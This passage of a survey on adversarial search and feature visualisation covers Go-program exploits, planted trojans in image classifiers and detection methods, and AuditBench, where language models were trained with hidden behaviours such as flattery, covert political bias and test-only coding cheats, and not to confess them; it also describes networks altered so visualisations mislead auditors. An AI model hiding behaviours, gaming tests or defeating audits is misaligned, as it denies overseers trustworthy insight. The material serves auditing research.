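The third defence is most useful as a test of whether convolution causes the fault. The transformer has no convolutional network and trained only on its own games, but the ring attack still worked, so convolution can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, reaching top professional level only with about 32,768 visits, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the fault.

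KataGo's developer gives a more detailed explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Rings are rare in self-play, and a fight around one can develop in an enormous number of ways. The network learns ordinary fights well, but little of that knowledge transfers to rings. Any one adversary exploits only one or two of the many gaps, so closing those leaves the rest open.

The "gift" attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network's outputs for these positions didn't change with the version of the rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The fault is only two or three moves deep, so KataGo can avoid it by searching more.

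*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers and reports that this lowers the average probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is weak evidence of a lasting repair. Tseng and colleagues say that an earlier version of this work was evaluated on positions from the original ring attack. KataGo's hand-written positions had also stopped that attack almost completely, until a newly trained adversary brought it back.

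### How often a repair lasted

Of the repairs to trained networks in these cases, only the rule against passing too early clearly held up against a new search. Wang and colleagues checked that their second adversary won none of its games by getting the network to pass too early. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, contrasts this patch with the difficulty of defending against the ring attack. The patch makes the faulty behaviour impossible, so it doesn't depend on what the network learns from examples. It was possible only because someone could state exactly when passing is safe, and nobody has a comparable rule for rings.

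All three attempts to remove the ring attack by changing the network's training or design mostly shifted the fault elsewhere, though they often made it harder to exploit. SpuFix and the edits of Ju and colleagues reduced the errors they targeted, but the reported scores come from known spurious features and fixed test sets, not from a new search for whatever the corrected networks rely on instead. If the Go researchers had stopped at the same point, they would have reported only that KataGo's win rate against the original adversary had risen from 3% to nearly 100%.

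These cases are too few to give a general success rate, especially since researchers are more likely to publish striking failures. They do suggest that the success of a repair depends more on the cause of the failure than on the quality of the search. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the failure has a single cause, a wrong colour order in the surrounding code, which a programmer can fix. The anomalous tokens probably came from a mismatch between two sets of text, which developers can also correct. The ring attack probably comes from a gap in what self-play teaches, and neither the hand-written positions nor the nine rounds of adversarial training filled it.

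Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so they believe that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, since training the adversaries over their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. They suggest looking for attacks that take less computing power to find, or training the program against a varied population of opponents. KataGo's training site released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against them, so it is unknown whether they still have the fault.

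## Tests with faults planted on purpose

It is hard to check what a probe finds on a natural bug, such as the dumbbells with arms that Google's researchers found in 2015. These may point to a spurious feature, but nobody knows the full answer beforehand. Researchers can create a known answer by planting the fault themselves. A trojan is a fault that someone has trained into a network, and its trigger is the input feature that sets it off. Whoever planted the trojan knows the trigger and can check whether a search recovers it.

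A common way to plant a trojan is to alter the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), stamped a white square on the corner of some training images and gave them all the same label. The resulting networks assigned that label to more than 97% of stamped test images, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Testing on ordinary images therefore gives little sign of the trojan.

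### The smallest trigger that works on every image

An adversarial example only has to fool the network on one image, but a trigger has to work on almost any image. *Neural Cleanse* therefore searches for a single mask *m* and pattern Δ to apply to a whole set of clean images. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern supplies the new colours:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ

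For a suspected target class *t*, the search

minimises the average of *L*(*x*′, *t*) + λ × (sum of the values in *m*)

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident that the altered images belong to *t*, and the second keeps the trigger small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. Since an auditor doesn't know the target class, the program repeats the search for every class and looks for one with an unusually small trigger.

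To decide which trigger sizes are unusual, it measures how far each one is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all the distances. It flags a class if the result is above 2 and the trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose the triggers for five classes have sizes of 20, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 5, so the first class scores 80/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, and is flagged.

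A small trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The two-feature network, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, has no trojan, but setting *b* to 3 makes the answer "yes" for every value of *a*. No value of a single feature makes the answer "no" for every input, so a trigger for "no" has to replace both features. This difference in trigger size comes from the network's normal computation.

In *Neural Cleanse*'s tests, all six networks with trojans had a class above the threshold, and none of the matching clean networks did. But in one infected network, which recognises 1,283 faces, the program flagged 23 wrong classes along with the right one.

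The triggers the search found didn't always look like the planted ones. It found the white squares in the right place, but with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. In two other networks, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the search found a trigger in a different part of the image, less than a sixth of the size of the original. This trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search had identified the infected class but not the planted trigger, so an auditor who looked for the found pattern in real images could miss the attack.

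### Ruling out implausible triggers

A gradient search always ends somewhere, so it returns a trigger for every class even if the network is clean. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at the false ones for a network that reads traffic signs and added four penalties to the objective:

- One penalises large masks, and also any colour in the pattern that falls outside the mask.
- One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes triggers made of scattered specks.
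- One requires the network to classify the image correctly once the masked area is blank. A trigger that covers the number on a speed sign would fail this.
- One requires the trigger to produce the target class on its own, without the rest of the image, which discourages surplus pixels.

The last penalty resembles the search for the part of an image that is enough for a decision. Guo and colleagues report that their method detected and reconstructed triggers much better than *Neural Cleanse*, which almost completely failed in their tests when the trigger's size, shape and position varied.

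However, the penalties are a prior for one kind of trigger. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image, because they expected attackers to avoid covering the main object. A search with these penalties could easily reject a trigger that doesn't fit this description.

### Twelve trojans in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used more varied triggers and tested whether images found by optimisation help people identify them. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four of each type in the table. The third column gives the share of training images they altered for each trojan, and the last gives how often the network output the wrong class when the trigger was added to test images.

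| Type | Examples | Images altered | Trigger works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the image | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style: the whole image redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

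For the natural features, the researchers changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object. Half of the patch and style triggers were meant to work on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan" but was not supposed to affect other objects. Planting all the trojans lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

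The researchers tested nine methods. Eight synthesise images, and the other uses synthesised images to pick out natural ones. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers put the ten that best met the method's objective into a survey. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options with similar colours or meanings, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

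*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that 49% of answers were correct with the best method. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from people who recognised it.

### Which searches helped

Four of the nine methods were versions of activation maximisation. Two maximised the logit of the target class, and two maximised the activations of inner neurons that contribute to it. To choose these neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and selected the ten whose doubling raised the target logit most. Images made for these neurons were less helpful than images made for the logit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that images of individual neurons show many features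 unrelated to the trojan.

How the optimiser represented the image mattered at least as much. Maximising the target logit was among the least successful methods with the Fourier parametrisation, but among the most successful when the optimiser instead adjusted a small network that generates the image. The trojans and the survey were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the search constrains the image.

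Two other successful methods searched for patches that would cause the error when pasted into photographs. One adjusted the inputs and activations of an image generator to make each patch, and the other retrained the generator to produce many. The last successful method, SNAFUE, starts with such synthetic patches and looks for natural pictures that cause similar activations in the network. It takes the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that fool the network most. These pictures are easier to describe than synthetic images, but the method can only find pictures that are in its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the collection of about 265,000 pictures, SNAFUE returned the right patch for only two of the four trojans.

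TABOR did about as badly as the Fourier parametrisation. Casper and colleagues first reproduced its published results on small triggers and then tuned it for their own larger ones, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its poor performance.

People who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, but not significantly better, in the statistical sense, than those who saw images from the best single method. No method succeeded on the style triggers, though some answers about styles were still right, perhaps because meaningless noise looked slightly more like the correct option than like the other options. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a failed search look better than it was. Replacing the participants with CLIP would have been cheaper, but CLIP was less accurate and less consistent.

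### Looking straight at the trigger

Casper and colleagues gave saliency methods an easier task. They took 100 images with a planted patch and tested whether 16 methods highlighted it. They scored each method by the correlation between the pixels it highlighted and the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only one, occlusion, did so consistently on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. It is simple and has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones and groups of features that act together.

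This comparison favours synthesis, because the saliency methods did poorly even with images containing the trigger, which an auditor would rarely have. But the scores aren't directly comparable. The saliency methods were scored on how well they located a patch, so a map that highlighted only the smiley's mouth would have lost marks for missing the rest. People taking the survey had to identify the trigger, which they could have done from a fragment.

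### Four secret triggers

The 2024 competition used the same network and set two challenges, the first of which was to beat the survey's score of 49%. Yun and colleagues set a new record by retraining an image generator to produce patches, with an added term that stops the patches from resembling the target class. Without such a term, a search for patches that make the network classify an image as a goose may produce pictures of geese.

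The second challenge was to identify four natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Entrants knew which class each trigger produced and could use any method.

| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
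| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Nicolson got all four right without synthesising any images. His method, TextCAVs, translates a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the logit of the class. It does the same for an ordinary ImageNet network and ranks words by the difference. If the direction for "carrot" raises the logit of "drum" only in the network with trojans, carrots are a likely trigger. The method is fast, but it can find only triggers on its list of words, which came from a language model.

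Both entries with four correct answers used an ordinary network. Yun and colleagues compared the predictions of the network with trojans to those of a clean one, which removes the features that any network would associate with the class. Nguyen's incorrect answer "boxing gloves", found with SNAFUE, is probably such a feature, since gloves and punching bags often appear together. An auditor investigating a new model may have no clean version to compare it with.

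The competition's report concludes that people can now identify every patch and natural-feature trigger with at least one of the methods, but that style triggers remain hard to identify. It does not establish whether the tools fail to reproduce styles or people fail to recognise them.

### Telling an abnormal network from a normal one

An auditor may first want to know whether anything is wrong at all. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained or collected 24 abnormal ResNet-50s and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They tested four saliency methods and one optimisation-based probe, called Caricatures. For a photograph *x*, a Caricature is the image *x*′ that

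maximises Φ(*x*′) · Φ(*x*)

where Φ is the response of one layer and the dot means multiplying the two responses number by number and adding up the results. The image therefore exaggerates whatever the layer detects in the photograph.

For each method, they measured how different a network's pictures were from those of the normal networks:

score = average distance to the normal networks' pictures / average distance between the normal networks' own pictures

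They averaged this score over 50 ordinary photographs and flagged a network if its average was higher than every normal network's. The table gives the number of networks flagged.

| What was abnormal | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated gradients | Other three saliency methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on noisy, restyled or adversarial images | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 each |
| Trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 to 4 |
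| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures flagged every network with a trojan, although none of the 50 photographs contained a trigger. But half of these networks had trained on data in which 30% to 50% of the images were poisoned, compared with one in 3,000 for each patch in Casper and colleagues' network. Such heavy poisoning probably also changes how the network processes ordinary photographs. None of the methods detected the networks that had trained without any images of a certain class, perhaps because classes share most of their features.

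Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures reveal which inputs cause the abnormal behaviour. For the trojans, a saliency map of an image with the trigger scored higher than a map of an ordinary image at least 94% of the time. Caricatures were mostly close to chance, except in the last of the seven layers, where the rates were 69% to 93%. The saliency methods did far better here than in the test by Casper and colleagues. One reason may be that Denain and Steinhardt compared every map with maps from normal networks, which again removes what all the networks have in common.

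### Hidden behaviours in language models

ContextBench and the tests of SALVE also used planted faults, but they only compared ways of searching for text. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of auditing tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it when asked. The behaviours include flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

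The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each combination of target model and tool set, with 13 tool sets in all. The table gives six of the results.

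| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The target continues raw text, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The target must begin its answer with given words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

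Without the helper model, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. One problem was that the auditor often neglected them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never used it. When the target had to be more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor.

None of the tools uses an optimiser to search for inputs. The helper model writes a variety of prompts, but no algorithm scores and improves them step by step. Petri comes closest, because it probes the target over several turns and keeps the 50 conversations it rates most concerning or bizarre. *AuditBench* therefore provides no evidence about whether a gradient search over text would help an auditor.

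Its results show that a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. SAE latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor could also fail to follow up on a fluent input found by optimisation.

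Which tools worked depended strongly on how the behaviour was planted. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because it prompts the model to write something like those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

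### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be much easier than real debugging, because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. They cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who give an exact meaning to strength. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average performance on images with a certain feature when exactly *k* of its training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

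*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Khaddaj and colleagues built a successful detector by assuming that a trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if one more training example containing it helps the network a lot with that feature. A rare dog breed is therefore a stronger feature than sky, which an extra picture does little to help with. They argue that if the assumption were false, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

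The 12 trojans only partly fit the assumption. The patches worked in over 90% of test images after very little poisoning, so the network had clearly learned them well. The natural-feature triggers, including the secret ones, worked in only 18% to 43%. Tagade and Rumbelow found in the competition that maximising the logit tended to hide trojans behind stronger natural features of the class, and they had to change their objective. The style triggers are the best evidence that searches can miss even a strong trigger, since they worked in at least 82% of test images but no search recovered them. A search also has to be able to produce the trigger, and a person has to recognise it.

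The tests were easier than real debugging in other ways. In the benchmark and the competition, the searches started from the class known to be affected, and the survey listed the right answer among eight options. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognise. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over ordinary training.

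These tests are harder in other ways, because they count only the planted fault as a correct answer. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that networks also have natural triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10. A probe that found one of these triggers would reveal something true about the network, but the test would count it as an error. Sheshadri and colleagues' test has the same problem, since their auditor may report a quirk that Llama already had.

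Some direct evidence on natural bugs comes from Casper and colleagues, who used SNAFUE to search for natural pictures that would make a ResNet-18 confuse similar classes. Pasting in a cat made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and pasting in young children made it mistake a bicycle built for two for a tricycle. Of the 50,000 pictures they tested, 6.9% caused the intended mistake in at least half of the images they were pasted into, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one picture in 1,000 did so. SNAFUE can therefore find natural faults, despite its mixed record on trojans, but nobody knows how many it missed.

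A success on a planted fault therefore shows that a method can find that kind of fault under those conditions, but doesn't show how often it would find natural bugs. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy for this reason, and argue that failing them is strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about their own benchmark and say it is unclear how much a failure should count against a tool. That seems right for a tool's overall value, but a failure still matters for the type of fault tested. For example, an auditor might think there is a 10% chance that a network contains a patch trojan. If a search would expose it half the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If the auditor instead thinks there is a 10% chance of a style trigger, and the search never finds those, finding nothing leaves the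 chance at 10%.

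## Whether a found input explains behaviour on ordinary inputs

Researchers know what a search should find when they have planted a fault themselves, but not when they search for the image that excites an unfamiliar unit. In that case, even a clear image may be a wrong explanation. The image is faithful if it matches what the network computes on natural inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail in two ways. Two units can behave alike on natural inputs but have different found images, or they can share a found image but behave differently on natural inputs.

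### The argument behind feature visualisation

Researchers who use a found image to explain a unit usually rely on three premises, though they rarely spell them out:

1. The found input excites the unit strongly.
2. What excites the unit strongly shows what it detects.
3. What it detects explains its behaviour on natural inputs.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues suggested that the input pattern that produces a unit's highest response could be a good first approximation to what the unit does. *Feature Visualization* went further and recommended optimisation as a way to learn what a model is "really looking for", arguing that it separates causes from mere correlations. The argument is still used, for example by Yamauchi and colleagues, who take the image that most excites a set of contributing neurons to represent the features those neurons encode.

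The argument works for a unit that responds to only one thing, and responds more strongly when there is more of it. For other units, any one of the three premises can fail while the other two hold.

### Whether the image excites the unit

The first premise is the easiest to check, since it takes only one run of the network on the found image. Görgün and colleagues made images for the classes of DenseNet121, a convolutional network, and ran the same network on them. It assigned only 15.5% of the images from the Fourier method and 9.2% of those from MACO to the intended class. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, the figures were 60.1% and 66.1%. In the failed images, the researchers found irrelevant features that led the network to unrelated classes.

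A wrong label doesn't prove that the search failed to raise the intended logit, because another class's logit may have risen even more. The evidence on single units is mixed. Görgün and colleagues found that images from the Fourier method usually excited inner units of ResNet-50 less than the best photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues used much the same method on a ResNet-50 but report that found images usually caused far higher activations than natural ones. In an adversarially trained version, the activations were closer, and a photograph excited some units slightly more. The teams studied different units and may have measured activation differently. A researcher can't assume the first premise and should report the activation next to each image.

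### From the peak to the rest of the range

The second premise is harder to defend, because we can infer little about a unit's other responses from its highest one. Suppose two units each take a single number *x* between 0 and 1, and one responds with *x* while the other responds with *x* to the 20th power. Both respond with 0 at *x* = 0 and with 1 at *x* = 1, so a search for the highest and lowest responses returns the same results for both. But at *x* = 0.9, the first unit's response is 0.90 and the second's is 0.12. The first responds with more than 0.5 to half of all inputs, while the second does so only for inputs above about 0.966.

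A dataset search wouldn't distinguish these units either. Both rank all inputs in the same order, so they have the same top ten examples in any dataset. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record their activation values for inputs from the whole range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They treat a unit as a function *f* whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The search gives the reader the inputs with the lowest and highest responses, along with those two responses. The reader can then use any rule to predict *f*(*x*) for every *x* from this information. The rule's error is the largest gap between the predicted and true responses.

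One possible rule ignores the found inputs and always predicts a response halfway between the lowest and the highest. Its error is never more than

(highest response − lowest response) / 2

The first theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. Whatever the unit and whatever the rule, there is another function with the same found inputs and the same extreme responses on which the rule's error is at least this large. The proof needs only two simple functions. If the lowest response is 0 at *x* = 0 and the highest is 1 at *x* = 1, they are

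*f*₁(*x*) = the larger of 0 and 2*x* − 1

*f*₂(*x*) = the smaller of 1 and 2*x*

At *x* = 0.5, *f*₁ is 0 and *f*₂ is 1. Both functions have the same found inputs, so the rule has to make the same prediction for both, and that prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A network can compute either function with a single ReLU, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. A second theorem concerns the easier question of whether the response to an input is closer to the highest response or the lowest. At *x* = 0.5, any answer is again wrong for one of the two functions.

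### What one has to know in advance

A reader who already knows something about the unit might be able to predict more from the found inputs. The table shows what such a reader can predict with certainty. "No" means that for nearly every function of this kind, another function of the same kind has the same found inputs but makes the prediction wrong.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Exact response | Approximate response | Closer to highest or lowest? |
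| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It always rises or always falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never bends downwards | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No | No |
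| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It always gives the same response | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The units *x* and *x*²⁰ are both increasing and convex, so the example already illustrates two of these rows. Convexity helps a little, since it reduces the error possible under even the best rule from half the range to a quarter.

A limit on how fast the response can change helps more. Both *f*₁ and *f*₂ rise at a rate of 2. If the reader knew that the unit's response couldn't change at a rate above 1, it would have to follow a straight line from 0 to 1, and the found inputs would determine every response. Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks with a lower limit also tend to resist adversarial examples. This gives some theoretical support to the observation that adversarially trained networks produce clearer images, although the limit would have to be very low for a guarantee.

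The "No" in the row for linear units with several inputs may be the most surprising, and the two-feature network shows the reason for it. That network's score is 3*a* + 4*b* − 5. A network with the score 6*a* + *b* − 5 has the same minimum, −5 at (0, 0), and the same maximum, 16 at (3, 3). But for the input (0, 3), the first score is 7 and the second is −2, so the two networks give opposite answers.

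A prior can sometimes remove this ambiguity. If the optimiser subtracts *a*² + *b*² from the objective, it ends at (1.5, 2) for the first network and (3, 0.5) for the second. These points are proportional to the weights, (3, 4) and (6, 1), so they show how the networks differ. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such a penalty could make linear units predictable. The found input no longer has the highest score, but it is more informative about the network. This works only because the unit is linear, and nobody has a comparable rule for a deep network.

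### How much a worst case matters

The theorems rule out a guarantee that predictions from found images are correct, but they don't show that such predictions are usually wrong, since trained networks may be easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. How often this happens is an open problem.

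Tagade and Rumbelow reply that any evaluation has the same weakness, because two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They conclude that found images should complement ordinary tests. They are right that both have this weakness, but randomly drawn inputs give stronger evidence about ordinary behaviour. Suppose a prediction about a unit holds for 300 photographs drawn at random. If the prediction were wrong for 1% of such photographs, the chance of seeing no error in 300 would be about 5%, so the error rate is probably below 1%. We can't estimate the error rate this way from an image chosen because it is extreme.

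A better way to judge the typical case is to run the search where other experiments have already established the answer. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) does this with a network that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, a brain region known to respond to faces, the search found face-like images in every run. This supports the second premise in this case. The paper still warns that the patterns found go beyond anything in natural inputs, so it is risky to infer from them what a brain region "really encodes".

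The clearest face in that experiment wasn't the image with the highest activation. The paper therefore recommends running the search several times and choosing a representative image by eye. This is reasonable when researchers already know what the unit responds to, but otherwise it lets them pick whichever image best fits their guess, and the published image will look more convincing than the full set of runs.

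The premise also clearly fails for some units. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's face neuron responded most strongly to dogs' faces and less strongly to people's, and some units respond to several unrelated things. Geirhos and colleagues' theory implies that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. To test this, they measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step of the search to the next in 84 units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the straightness of the whole search path made no difference, and they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

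### Networks altered to show arbitrary pictures

The third premise connects the found image to natural inputs. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can break this connection. They altered Inception-V1 so that visualisations of its last-layer units showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which its first answer is right, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce almost the same image without changing the accuracy. Adversarial training offered little protection, since they could also do this to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

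The altered networks also made nearly the same predictions as the originals on a set of images that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The predictions matched for 98.6% of the images with Inception-V1 and for all of them with ResNet-50.

This matters most for audits. A company could have a reason to hide how its model works from a regulator, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation isn't reliable for an auditor who didn't train the model. They don't know how realistic this threat is. They think an auditor who suspected a particular alteration could probably detect it, but they expect that, as with adversarial attacks and defences, people would find a way around each new detector. Looking at dataset examples instead doesn't solve the problem, because other researchers have changed which natural images activate a unit most strongly while leaving its visualisation the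 same.

The experiment shows that an image found by optimisation can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but it gives no reason to think that this is common in networks that were not trained to mislead.

### The similarity check

To see whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered Inception-V1 processes found images in the same way as photographs. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If an image found for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, that image and a photograph of a cat should excite many of the same units as they pass through the network.

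They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They ran these images and ordinary photographs through the network and recorded the activations in up to 138 layers and sub-layers. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a found image and those for a photograph of the same class. They then rescaled the result:

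score = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s* is the average correlation between found images and photographs of the same class, *s*₁ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and *s*₀ is the average for photographs of two different classes. For example, if *s* were 0.32, *s*₁ 0.5 and *s*₀ 0.3, the score would be 0.1.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a found image of a class and photographs of unrelated classes produced responses about equally unlike the network's response to photographs of that class. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

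The late rise is weak evidence that the images are faithful. The search rewards a high response in the last layer, so we would expect the layers just before it to respond similarly. Similar responses also don't guarantee that an image is faithful, since metamers match a photograph's response almost perfectly in a late layer and can still look like noise.

Found images might fail the check simply because they are unlike the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the check using two other sets of photographs for comparison. One contains newer photographs of the same classes, which classifiers find harder, and the other contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other far more than found images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Either the difference from the training data isn't the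 cause, or found images differ from that data much more than photographs of objects outside its classes do.

### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence fully supports this only for the method, units and network they tested, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

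The check could also fail a faithful image. It compares all the activations in a layer, including their positions. An image that repeats a dog's face all over will therefore cause different activations from a photograph with one dog in the middle, even if the network detects the same face in both. The check also counts activations that have no effect on the class. Photographs of dogs often share a grass background, which raises their similarity to each other, so a found image with only the features that affect the class would score lower because it has no grass. These effects could explain part of the gap, though probably not a score near 0 in layers that detect parts of objects.

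An unfaithful image can also pass this test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all the cows stand on grass. If its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process the image much as it processes photographs of cows, but the viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be faithful. Given the problems with layout and background, even "necessary" may be too strong, but if a method's images score near 0 through most of a network, the low scores need a good explanation.

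### More natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow presented *Prototype Generation* at a 2023 workshop to answer an earlier version of this criticism. They explain in a later report by Casper and colleagues that stronger priors could make features easier to recognise, but that they wanted to avoid sensible-looking artefacts that misrepresent what the model has learned. On average, their images were slightly closer than single photographs to the typical activations of a class, though this varied by layer. The table gives the number of layers in which they were closer.

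| Measure | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute differences | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Rank correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |

These results are much better than those Geirhos and colleagues obtained with the same network design, InceptionV1. So the earlier images failed at least partly because of the method that produced them, and a found image doesn't have to take an unusual path through the network.

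However, Geirhos and colleagues compared found images with individual photographs, while Tagade and Rumbelow compared them with an average over 100 photographs. A response close to the average can be unnatural. Suppose that half the photographs of a class excite one neuron, giving the activations (1, 0), and the other half excite another, giving (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). A found image that gives exactly (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the average than any photograph is, but no photograph causes that response. Tagade and Rumbelow also tuned their method to raise the rank correlation, so the correlation partly measures how well the tuning worked.

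Later work has the same difficulty. Görgün and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations in a classifier's second-to-last layer for photographs of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images from the Fourier method all fell on one point away from the photographs, while those from VITAL fell in the middle of the right clusters. But VITAL optimises for something close to this. The map also covers only one late layer, and the doubts Geirhos and colleagues raised are mostly about earlier layers.

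*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed priors may add a bias from outside the network, and proposes another method, EnergyDPS, meant to visualise inner units without loss. Matching natural images more closely could help with the third premise, but none of these methods overcomes the limits on the second, because even a perfectly natural image is only one input and doesn't show how the unit responds to the others.

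### Natural examples beside the found image

Few researchers rely on found images alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, shows them next to the pieces of photographs that most strongly activate the same direction in the network. For classes such as "chain saw" and "golf ball", it reports that the found images reflect the relevant concepts. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using both. Photographs pass their similarity check automatically, because the network processes them as photographs.

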